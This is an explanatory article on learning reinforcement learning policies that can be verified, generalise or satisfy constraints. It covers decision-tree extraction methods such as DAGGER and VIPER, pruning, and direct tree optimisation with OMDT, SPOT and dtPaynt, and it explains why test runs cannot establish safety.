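# Learning reinforcement learning policies that can be verified, generalise or satisfy constraints

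## Policies and the three properties asked of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The agent learns a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to games, robot control, traffic control and driving.

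Most policies today are deep neural networks, which compute the agent's actions using thousands or millions of numerical weights. Nobody can tell what the agent will do in a given situation by reading the weights, so developers usually judge a policy by its average reward over a set of test runs. That may be enough for a video game. In driving or medicine, people may also want a proof that the policy never takes certain actions, evidence that it can handle situations absent from training, or a guarantee that its actions stay within fixed limits. Research on these demands has mostly used games, simulated robots and small planning problems, so its results apply primarily to those settings.

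### A decision problem with two states

The usual model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

Take a factory machine that is either working or worn. At each step the agent either runs it or services it.

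| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | run | 10 | working or worn, each with probability 0.5 |
| working | service | 0 | working |
| worn | run | 2 | worn |
| worn | service | 0 | working |

One sensible policy is to run the machine while it is working and service it once it is worn. The policy's return is the total reward it collects. This total could be unlimited if the machine never stops, so researchers usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Values such as 0.99 are common, but γ = 0.5 keeps the arithmetic short.

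V(s) is the expected return from state s. For this policy, V(working) = 16 and V(worn) = 8, and these values are consistent with each other. Running a working machine gives 10 now plus half the average of 16 and 8, which totals 16. Servicing a worn machine gives nothing now plus half of 16, which is 8.

The Q-function gives the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

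Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

R is the reward, P is the transition probability, and the sum runs over all next states s′. In the worn state, Q is 8 for servicing and 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 for running, so a single mistake there lowers the return by 2. In the working state, Q is 16 for running and 8 for servicing, so a single mistake lowers it by 8. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses such differences in Q to decide which states a decision tree most needs to get right when it imitates a neural network.

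A policy can also be described by its state-action frequencies. The frequency x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Vos and Verwer (2023) state in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* that these frequencies must balance: the agent leaves a state as often as it starts or arrives there, with arrivals discounted.

Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a)

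The left-hand sum runs over actions, the right-hand sum runs over previous states and actions, and p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. If the machine starts in the working state, the balance equation gives x(working, run) = 1.6 and x(worn, service) = 0.4, and the other two frequencies are zero. Multiplying each frequency by its reward gives 1.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 16, the same return as before. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) point out that any non-negative numbers that satisfy the balance equation correspond to a valid policy. An optimiser can therefore search over frequencies, and a limit on how often the agent does something becomes a linear inequality.

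### Four forms of policy

The policy for the factory machine fits in two lines. Most problems have far too many states to list this way, so their policies need a more compact form.

A neural network computes its action from the features of the state through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Networks are comparatively easy to train because a small change to a weight changes the output only a little, so we can use calculus to find how to improve all the weights at once. But each decision depends on so many weights that no single weight amounts to a rule.

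A decision tree policy chooses its action through a sequence of threshold tests, such as "is the speed above 0.3?". Vos and Verwer stress that a person can work through a small tree by hand in reasonable time and can understand each test by itself. Training is harder because moving a threshold changes nothing until some state crosses it, and then the action flips, so there is no gradient to follow. Searching through all the trees also quickly becomes infeasible. A full tree of depth three has seven tests and eight leaves. With four features, ten possible thresholds for each and two actions, there are already about 42 trillion combinations. A designer also cannot simply fit the tree to a fixed table of states and good actions because, as Xiong and colleagues note, a decision in one state changes how often the agent meets the others.

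A programmatic policy is written as code. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The program computes three scores from the position p and the velocity v and takes the action with the highest:

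- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

A reader can work out the car's strategy with a calculator. Near the valley floor, at p = −0.5 and at rest, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the car pushes right. If it is rolling left at 0.01, the scores become 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left, which builds up momentum.

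Finite-state machines add memory. Such a policy has a small number of internal modes, each with its own action and rules for switching to another mode. If the agent in the factory could not observe wear, it could still run the machine three times, service it and start again. A diagram with four modes would show everything it can do.

Excluding multi-level hierarchies, trees are the most common readable form of policy that Saulières counts. Ten works learn a tree directly, and seventeen train one to imitate an opaque policy.

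### What each property means

A policy is verified when someone has proved that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do or must never do. To interpret such a proof, one needs to know the specification, the states it covers and the model of the environment it assumes. Specifications often combine conditions that must always hold with events that must eventually happen. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices for ever, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. Other specifications concern a single decision. A typical one in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) requires that a robot with an obstacle directly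 ahead never choose "forward", even if its sensor readings are slightly off. Verifiers can check this without a model of the environment, but whether the robot ever collides depends on how the environment responds to a whole series of actions.

The collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, designed for unmanned aircraft, shows how much a safety result depends on the property checked and the assumptions made. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed a version in which 45 neural networks issue the turn commands. Much earlier work had checked single decisions, for example that the system commands a turn when an intruder approaches head-on. Bak and Tran asked whether the two aircraft could ever come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They proved that this cannot happen if the system's own aircraft flies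 at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but found collisions below 1,000 feet per second. Their model assumes perfect sensors, instant obedience to commands and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and the proof applies to a version of the system that rounds the state before the networks receive it.

Bastani and colleagues proved a narrower result for cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart must keep a hinged pole upright. Their proof covers the first ten time steps and assumes that the pole starts close to upright and that the physics is approximated as linear.

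Generalisation concerns situations outside the training range, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance in such situations among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot policies. To assess a claim of generalisation, one has to know which new situations it covers and whether it rests on measurement or proof. Suppose the agent learned on one machine and now controls others whose probability p of wearing out at each run differs from the first machine's. A developer could try the policy on twenty of them and report the average return. In this small example, algebra gives a lower bound for every p, because the expected return from the working state is 10 / (0.5 + 0.25p), which never falls below 13.3. But the formula assumes that servicing always works, so the bound gives no guarantee for a machine on which it sometimes fails.

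Constraints vary in strictness. A limit on an average still allows individual runs to exceed it. Suppose the expected discounted total of services must be at most 0.5. The sensible policy complies because it averages 0.4, but in half of all runs the machine wears out at the first step. The service that follows uses up the whole 0.5, and the next one exceeds it. A stricter constraint applies at every step, such as "never run a worn machine". A designer can enforce it with a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs. Constraints can also apply within a single action that has many parts. With ten machines and mechanics for only three, the agent must choose which machines to service at each step. Only 176 of the 1,024 possible selections are in the feasible set, the actions that satisfy every constraint in the current state.

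None of the three properties implies another. The sensible policy provably never leaves the machine worn for two steps in a row, as long as servicing works. On a machine where one service in ten fails, the same policy will eventually break that rule, so it does not generalise despite its proof. A neural network might do well on a hundred unfamiliar machines without any proof about its behaviour. A policy that services the machine in every state satisfies the constraint "never run a worn machine" everywhere but earns nothing.

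### Where readability comes in

Researchers often present readable policies as the way to get these properties. Kohler and colleagues point out that the field has no clear definition of interpretability. Most researchers agree that it concerns how well a person can follow the step from state to action. This could mean the work needed to compute one action by hand or the work needed to read the entire policy. A large tree can be easy to compute an action from but hard to read in full, because each decision uses only one path through it.

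A policy small enough to read can still have a flaw that testing misses. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of only 31 nodes for a simplified version of the video game Pong, and it played perfectly in test runs. They then gave the tree and the rules of the game to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and misses it. The tree's small size helped the researchers find the region where it acted badly, repair it by adding one test at the top, and prove that the repaired policy never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

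Readability gives no assurance that a policy will work in new conditions either. The three lines of the Mountain Car program contain constants for one car, and they don't show whether a car with a weaker engine would reach the top. Proof doesn't strictly require readability, since verification tools for neural networks exist, but Kohler and colleagues found that the time to verify a network rose steeply with its size.

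### Why test runs cannot establish safety

A test run shows how a policy behaves from one starting state under one sequence of chance events. A single failure is enough to refute a claim that the policy is safe, but a successful run does not establish safety for other starting states or sequences. A proof of safety covers every starting state and sequence that its model allows.

Two features of reinforcement learning widen the gap. First, as Marzari and colleagues emphasise, each action influences the next state, so small errors can build up and carry the agent to states that neither training nor testing reached. A policy that withstands small disturbances at every step may still fail over a long run. Second, the reward may measure something weaker than the property of interest, so a policy can earn a high reward and still fail. One of Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole trees earned the maximum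 reward of 200 but was not stable, meaning that the system did not settle at its target. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height.

Sampling can also miss rare failures. If *n* independent runs all succeed, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After fifty such runs, the rate could still be as high as 6%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs would take some 300,000 runs without a failure, under the same conditions that the agent will later face. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, selected well-trained agents that failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. A cart-pole agent failed 226 times and a Mountain Car agent 56 times. Random testing needed on average 492 tests to find the first cart-pole failure and 2,177 for Mountain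 Car, so an evaluation of fifty runs would have missed the cart-pole agent's failures about nine times in ten. Aiming the tests at difficult starting conditions cut the averages to 63 and 444, though a search that finds no failures still doesn't prove that there are none.

The contrast is starker for ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters from random starting points, with the aircraft also closing vertically, and found about seven collisions, or 0.07 per batch of 1.5 million. Their analysis instead works backwards from possible collisions to the states that could have led to them. Applied to the full operating range, it usually took less than a minute to find a genuine collision course. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back towards that path.

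## Extracting a decision tree from a trained neural network

Neural networks are easier to train than decision trees, so researchers often train a network, called the oracle, and then fit a tree, called the student, to copy it. Because the oracle gives an action for any state, fitting the tree becomes an ordinary classification problem, in which the tree learns from many state-action pairs to predict the action from the state. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues compared this approach with fitted Q-iteration, an older method that trains a tree policy without an oracle. A tree with a single test, copied from a network, earned the maximum reward of 200, while fitted Q-iteration reached only 104 after 200,000 practice runs.

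### Why plain copying fails

The simplest approach, behaviour cloning, is to run the oracle, record what it does and fit the student to the record. But the student's mistakes soon take it to states that the oracle never visited, and the record doesn't show what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this happen in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their oracle, a planning algorithm, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The student sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle. More recordings of the oracle didn't help, because none of them showed how to get unstuck.

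Suppose that an episode lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the student errs in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The student's extra cost can then be as high as T²ε, because the student can err at any of the T steps and one error can raise the cost of every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost could reach 10, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only one step.

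Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAGGER (Dataset Aggregation), collects data under the student's own policy. The first student learns from recordings of the expert and then plays, while the expert names the action it would have taken in each state the student reached. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to the data, trains a new student on everything collected so far and repeats. One test used a kart-racing game with a human expert and simple linear controllers, not trees, as students. Students trained by behaviour cloning kept falling off the track however many laps they learned from. DAGGER added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its student never fell off.

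DAGGER guarantees that the extra loss of reward is at most about uTε, where ε now refers to states that the students visit. The factor u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the factory machine in the previous section, u is 8, the loss from servicing a machine that is still working. When the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. When one mistake loses the reward for the rest of the episode, as when the pole falls in cart-pole, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

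Later theory has narrowed the case against plain copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain copying can avoid the quadratic growth if it is trained with the logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability the student gives to the expert's action. They also found that, with this loss, DAGGER-style interaction has no general advantage when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. But their main results assume that the student can represent the expert's policy exactly, which a small tree can rarely do when the expert is a large network. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* calls the resulting error irreducible because neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it.

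### How VIPER decides which states matter

A small tree has to disagree with its oracle somewhere, and some disagreements cost far more than others. DAGGER in its basic form counts them all equally. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, uses the oracle's Q-function to weight them. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the current policy is the oracle itself.
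2. Ask the oracle for its action in each of these states.
3. Add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from all the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the gap between the oracle's expected return and that of the worst action.
5. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that picks the threshold test that best separates the actions, splits the data and repeats the process on each part.

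After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

A state with two actions whose Q-values are 10 and 9 has a weight of 1, because the wrong action loses only 1. A state with Q-values of 10 and 0 has a weight of 10, so it appears ten times as often in the new training set. Suppose one leaf of the tree has to cover nine states of the first kind, where the oracle goes left, and one of the second kind, where it goes right. A simple majority vote picks left, which loses 10 in the one state of the second kind. The weighted vote picks right by 10 to 9, which loses 1 in each of the other nine states, or 9 in total.

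When there are more than two actions, the weight can exceed the reward that a mistake would lose. A state with Q-values of 10, 10 and 0 has a weight of 10, even though confusing the first two actions loses nothing. Some oracles have no Q-function, only a probability for each action, so VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of the Q-value. A state with two actions whose probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 then has a weight of about 4.6, while an even split has a weight of zero. This weight measures how far apart the probabilities are, which may not match the reward that a mistake would lose.

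### What the bound promises

For an idealised version of the algorithm called Q-DAGGER, Bastani and colleagues proved a limit on the student's expected cost J, which is the negative of its return. Leaving out lower-order terms, the two guarantees are:

- DAGGER: J(student) ≤ J(oracle) + uTε
- Q-DAGGER: J(student) ≤ J(oracle) + Tε′

ε′ already multiplies each mistake by the weight of the state where it occurs, so Q-DAGGER's bound isn't simply u times smaller than DAGGER's. DAGGER's bound treats every mistake as if it occurred in the state where mistakes do the most harm. Q-DAGGER's bound, unlike DAGGER's, therefore stays low when a student errs only in states where little is at stake.

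Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show that a policy can disagree with the oracle less often than another and still lose more return. The oracle walks left and, just before the end, turns down to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left agrees with the oracle at all but one step, yet it misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but it reaches a reward only slightly below T at the other end.

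Neither guarantee applies to trees, because the proofs require a convex loss, which has no local minima worse than the best solution where a learner could get stuck. The loss for a decision tree isn't convex, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, so VIPER uses the procedure as a heuristic. Another weakness is that CART chooses one test at a time, so it may miss a better combination.

### Trees that play well but nobody can read

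For Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree a short list of numbers describing the ball and the paddle, instead of the screen image. They then looked for the smallest tree that reached each score, up to the maximum of 21.

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's perfect tree is about a tenth the size of DAGGER's, which also made it much faster to check for robustness. But it still contains 384 tests, and earning the last point alone required a tree six times as large. The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, was harder. Its tree needed 9,757 nodes, far too many to read in full, and earned a reward of 4,014, against 4,189 for the network.

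Extracted trees have also been large in other applications. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, a 2024 paper on job scheduling, says that DAGGER normally produces huge trees and proposes training only on critical states to shrink them. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

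In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) extracted a smaller tree, with 199 nodes, from a network that switches connections in a power grid. An engineer can understand its first test, which concerns the position of one grid element. The tree picks the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states. As in the corridor example, we can't judge from this figure alone how well the tree would run the grid, because that depends on which states make up the other 21.7%.

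### INTERPRETER: trees as editable Python

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) aim to make extracted trees small enough to read and edit. Their method, INTERPRETER, keeps the rounds of DAGGER or Q-DAGGER but limits the number of leaves and allows tests on the difference between two features. In Pong, the important question is whether the paddle is above or below the ball. A tree can check this with one test on the difference between their heights, but it needs many thresholds if it can only test one feature at a time.

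Comparing pairs of features greatly increases the number of possible tests, so INTERPRETER first removes features that never change. In the submarine game Seaquest, this cut the features from 172 to 54. Finally, the method rewrites the tree as a Python program made of if-else statements and merges redundant branches. The whole process takes a few minutes on a laptop processor.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their oracles in six of eight Atari games. Among the simulated robots, they matched the oracle for the half-cheetah and a swimmer but failed to control Hopper and Walker2d. In the Atari games, trees without the pairwise tests performed far worse than the oracles.

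But VIPER's weighting made no clear difference. In the original Atari version of Pong, trees of equal size had similar average scores with and without it. Kohler and colleagues suggest that their oracle's Q-values may have been poor, or that using pairwise tests and limiting leaves rather than depth had already removed the weighting's advantage. VIPER's tenfold saving may therefore not hold for other oracles and kinds of tree.

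Some theory supports combining the student's own data with information about value. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a student that can query the expert in the states it reaches needs only enough capacity to represent the expert's Q-function, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. In their experiments, a method built on this idea beat DAGGER by the widest margin when the student was much smaller than the expert. But the students were small neural networks rather than decision trees, and the method learns its own value function instead of reweighting data as VIPER does.

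The main attraction of INTERPRETER is that people can edit the programs it produces. In Pong, the opponent's height tracks the ball's height so closely that one of the program's six tests used the opponent's height instead of the ball's. Policies that rely on this shortcut do badly if the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test, which prevented this failure and left performance in the normal game unchanged.

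In Seaquest, the reward favours shooting enemies over rescuing divers, so the agent never learned to bring divers to the surface. Adding a rule to go up whenever a diver is present raised the share of cases with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. Neither repair required retraining. Earlier work had already identified both flaws, so the examples show that the programs are easy to correct, but not that a reader would have spotted them.

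Small programs can also be hard to understand. Kohler and colleagues argue that the pairwise tests stay readable because they represent distances, and in a survey, 19 machine learning practitioners gave INTERPRETER's Pong policy the best ratings of four methods. But one test in their printed Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. Another program, which always chose the same actions as an expert's rules for fertilising maize, subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. Neither difference has an obvious meaning.

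### Pruning a finished tree

Another option is to grow a large tree and then cut it back. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with INTERPRETER's distillation method and allowed up to 1,024 leaves. On several simple tasks, the trees performed about as well as the networks. On the half-cheetah, however, the reward fell from the network's 8,898 to 5,023 before any pruning, and on Walker2d it fell from 3,917 to 1,815. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the trees had too few leaves. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Kohler and colleagues' report that 64 nodes were enough for the half-cheetah.

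They compared three ways to prune the tree. One limits its depth. Another stops splitting a node once nearly all its examples have the same action. The third, which did best in most environments, runs the policy and counts how often it visits each node. It then removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the policy again to measure the reward. If the reward has dropped too far, the algorithm restores the batch and tries each half separately. After every cut, it merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

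In cart-pole, the last round of pruning reduced the tree from eight leaves to six at no cost. The results for a continuous version of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task, were less orderly:

| Leaves | Average reward | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

Removing 97% of the leaves, which left 32, reduced the reward by only 13%, but removing one more leaf reduced it by another 38 points. The spreads are wide, so part of the 32-leaf tree's success may be luck. In most environments, Ringer and Tokic found a tree size below which the reward dropped sharply.

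Pruning the least visited branches is also a safety risk, because those branches handle rare situations and their loss may not show up in an average over test runs. Any proof about the original tree would have to be repeated for the pruned one.

When the transition probabilities are available, a decision tree can be pruned with a guaranteed limit on the loss in value. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) starts from an optimal policy for a known MDP instead of a neural network. The tool tries replacing each test that has two leaves below it with a single leaf. A model checker, which analyses the MDP itself rather than sampling runs, computes the value of each pruned tree. The tool keeps the cut that loses the least value and repeats until any further cut would exceed the allowed loss ε.

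One example is a robot that must cross a grid to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, with a 10% chance of sliding south at each move. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that don't affect the outcome reduces it to 21. If the robot's chance of success is allowed to fall by 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right to the side, then down. Across 38 benchmark models, an allowed loss of 0.01 gave trees of at most 15 nodes in 30 cases. Eighteen of these had just one node, which suggests that many of the benchmarks need very little decision-making. The guarantee covers the value from the initial state, so the policy may still do badly in states it seldom reaches.

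Pruning simplifies a tree that has already copied the network's strategy, which may be the wrong strategy for a small tree. Xiong and colleagues call this problem the imitation gap, where the best readable policy may behave quite differently from the best network. In Bastani and colleagues' corridor, nearly all the oracle's actions are "left", so a one-leaf tree fitted to them would go left and earn nothing, even though the best one-leaf tree always goes right.

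## Optimising a small decision tree directly

When a tree can contain only a few tests, imitation can waste them on states that the tree will never reach. Suppose a delivery robot starts at position 0 and turns left or right at each junction. Turning left at the start leads to a short road with junctions at positions 1 to 6, where the correct turns alternate, starting with right. Completing this road earns a reward of 10. Turning right at the start leads to a ring road with junctions at positions 7 to 12, where right is always correct. Completing it earns 9. A wrong turn on either road ends the trip with no reward.

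The oracle takes the short road. A tree needs seven tests on the position to copy all 13 of the oracle's decisions. With only three tests, the closest copies get two junctions on the short road wrong. One of these trees turns left at positions 0 to 2, right at 3, left at 4 and right from 5 onwards. It takes a wrong turn at position 1 and earns nothing, so its three tests only affect its actions at positions it never reaches.

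VIPER's weighting doesn't prevent this. If every position appears equally often in the data, each junction on the short road has a weight of 10, while the start has a weight of 1 because the other road gives nearly as much reward. The closest copies therefore all turn left at the start and then fail. A tree that has no tests and always turns right disagrees with the oracle at four positions instead of two, yet it gets a reward of 9.

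*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with a maze in which a robot's moves go wrong 10% of the time. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average but needs a tree of depth at least four. A policy that avoids an awkward corner takes 13.3 steps on average and fits into a tree of depth two. When several policies are optimal, a solver may return one that needs a large tree. In one of the paper's experiments, the optimal policy from a standard tool didn't fit into a tree of depth five, although another optimal policy fitted into a tree of depth two.

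### The best tree for a known model

Vos and Verwer do without an oracle. Their method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), takes a complete model of the MDP, with every transition probability and reward, and looks for the tree of a given size that has the highest return. Without the tree, this would be a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The solver would choose non-negative state-action frequencies x(s, a) that satisfy the balance equations and maximise the return:

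Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

OMDT adds binary variables, which must be 0 or 1, to describe the tree. They pick a feature and a threshold for each test and an action for each leaf. Further constraints send every state down the path that matches its features. Together, these determine π(s, a), which is 1 if the tree chooses action a in state s and 0 otherwise. One more constraint links the tree to the frequencies:

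x(s, a) ≤ M π(s, a), with M = 1/(1 − γ)

If the tree doesn't choose the action, the right-hand side is 0, so the frequency must be 0 too. If it does, the constraint has no effect, because all the frequencies add up to M. Since some variables must be whole numbers, the problem is now a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is much harder to solve.

For the factory machine, a tree with no tests must choose the same action in both states. If it always runs the machine, both servicing frequencies are zero. The balance equations then give x(working, run) = 4/3 and x(worn, run) = 2/3, for a return of 10 × 4/3 + 2 × 2/3 ≈ 14.7. Always servicing earns nothing, so "always run" is the best tree with no tests. Adding one test for wear raises the return to 16, the value of the sensible policy.

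A MILP solver keeps track of the best tree it has found and an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. When the best tree's return equals the bound, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal. If time runs out first, the difference between the two is the most that any other tree of that size could improve on it.

With only seven tests, OMDT's trees came close to the best return any policy could achieve in 8 of 13 environments. Vos and Verwer found that VIPER's trees, which are trained by imitation, often had lower returns than the best tree of the same size. In a 12-by-12 version of Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, VIPER's tree used part of its capacity on squares the agent never reached. But OMDT can be slow. Xiong and colleagues note that it took hours to outperform VIPER on tic-tac-toe and has been practical only for models of up to roughly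 10,000 states.

### Scaling up to larger models

OMDT is slow partly because the solver has to handle binary variables for every state. SPOT, Xiong and colleagues' method, also needs a complete model but divides the work into rounds. Each round computes the Q-function of the current tree, then searches for the tree whose actions have the highest total Q-value across the states. The new tree becomes the current tree for the next round. Because the Q-values stay fixed during the search, an action's score in one state doesn't depend on the actions chosen in other states, and the states are linked only because they share one tree.

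SPOT searches by branch and bound. It divides the possible trees into groups and calculates an upper limit on the score of any tree in each group. If this limit is no higher than the score of the best tree found so far, SPOT discards the whole group. To calculate the limit, it scores each state under whichever tree in the group is best for that state, which only requires checking the leaves that the state could reach. SPOT splits groups only by the trees' tests and leaf actions, and the number of these doesn't grow with the number of states.

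For a model of the FireWire network protocol with 4,093 states, one round took 11,528 seconds with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and 15.9 seconds with SPOT's search on ten processor cores. For a model with 7,958 states, SPOT took 43 seconds, while Gurobi hadn't finished after four hours. The number of states isn't the only source of difficulty, since neither approach could complete a round within the time limit for a 625-state game in which a tiger hunts an antelope.

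Faster rounds also didn't always lead to better trees. With an hour per model, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine models at depth three and on seven at depth four. For the FireWire model at depth three, SPOT's normalised return was −0.01, against 0.05 for OMDT. Starting SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes raised its return to 0.64 on FireWire but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.65 in the tiger game.

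Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT converges to the optimum if a tree of the permitted size can represent an optimal policy. In the maze and for the delivery robot, an optimal policy needs a larger tree. A new tree may then lead to states that the old one seldom visited and earn less reward than the old one, so SPOT keeps the best tree from all its rounds.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' tool, dtPaynt, takes a different approach to the same problem. It starts with the family of all trees of a given depth and repeats four steps:

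1. For each state, find the actions that at least one tree in the family could choose. Then let every state choose among its actions independently and compute the best policy. No tree in the family can do better than this policy.
2. If the policy is no better than the best tree so far, discard the family.
3. Otherwise, ask an SMT solver whether some tree in the family represents the policy exactly. If so, that tree is the best in the family.
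4. If not, use the solver's explanation of the conflict, which often involves only two states, to choose a test or leaf action on which to split the family in two. Apply the same steps to each half.

Given enough time, this procedure is certain to find the best tree, but most runs hit the 20-minute limit first, so their trees are not proven optimal. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPaynt with OMDT on 21 models at depths one to eight. The two performed similarly on small models, but OMDT never outperformed dtPaynt on the larger ones, which had up to 10,000 states. On three of these, dtPaynt came within 1% of the optimum while OMDT barely improved on a tree with no tests.

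The next table covers some larger models. The exact copies come from dtControl, a tool that turns a finished optimal policy into a tree. Values are scaled so that random actions score 0 and the optimal policy scores 1.

| Model | States | Tests in exact copy | Tests with dtPaynt | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij-20 | 1 million | 393,000 | 0 | 1 | 9 min |
| pacman-30 | 853,000 | 144 | 6 | 0.76 | 23 min |
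| firewire-t-3-600 | 1.1 million | 12 | 8 | 0.85 | 52 min |
| csma-Q4 | 1.5 million | 236 | 22 | 0.99 | 30 min |
| consensus-Q4 | 23,000 | 841 | 452 | 0.99 | 60 min |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because dtPaynt's policy picks an available action at random when the tree selects one that isn't available, and in this model that happens to be optimal.

For the last two models, dtPaynt couldn't find a good small tree from scratch. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead started with the large tree from dtControl and used dtPaynt to search for a smaller replacement for one branch at a time, keeping the rest of the tree fixed. In the model with 1.5 million states, they replaced 24 of the 34 branches they examined, which removed 90% of the tests and lowered the value by less than 1%. Unlike the pruning methods in the previous section, which only delete tests, this method can also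 change the strategy within a branch.

### Searching with only a simulator

*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina) presents an algorithm that needs a simulator rather than the transition probabilities. The simulator must be able to start from chosen states and must be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The designer also supplies a list of possible thresholds for each feature. The algorithm tries every tree up to a given size in the simulator and returns the one that reaches the goal fastest or, in tasks such as cart-pole, keeps going longest.

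Running every tree would take too long, so the algorithm uses each run to rule out other trees. Suppose the possible thresholds are 1, 2 and 3, and the tree tests whether a feature is at least 1. If the lowest value that passed the test during the run was 2.3, a threshold of 2 would have led to the same decisions, so the algorithm goes straight to 3. It also stops a run as soon as the tree can no longer beat the best one so far.

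For cart-pole trees of depth two, these skips cut the number of trees that had to be run from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from 3.1 to 0.2 seconds. The speed-up was smaller for pendulum swing-up, where the time fell from 13.8 to 3.2 seconds. Using 100 starting states instead of one raised the pendulum time only to 24 seconds, because a tree that fails from one state needs no further runs.

Search time grows exponentially with the size of the tree and the number of thresholds. At depth three, with 20 thresholds per feature, the search averaged between 5 and 7.5 minutes for cart-pole, Mountain Car and the pendulum. More thresholds can occasionally save time, though. Going from 10 to 15 per feature cut the average for cart-pole from 24 minutes to 10 seconds, because the search could stop once it found a tree that balanced the pole for the maximum of 10,000 steps.

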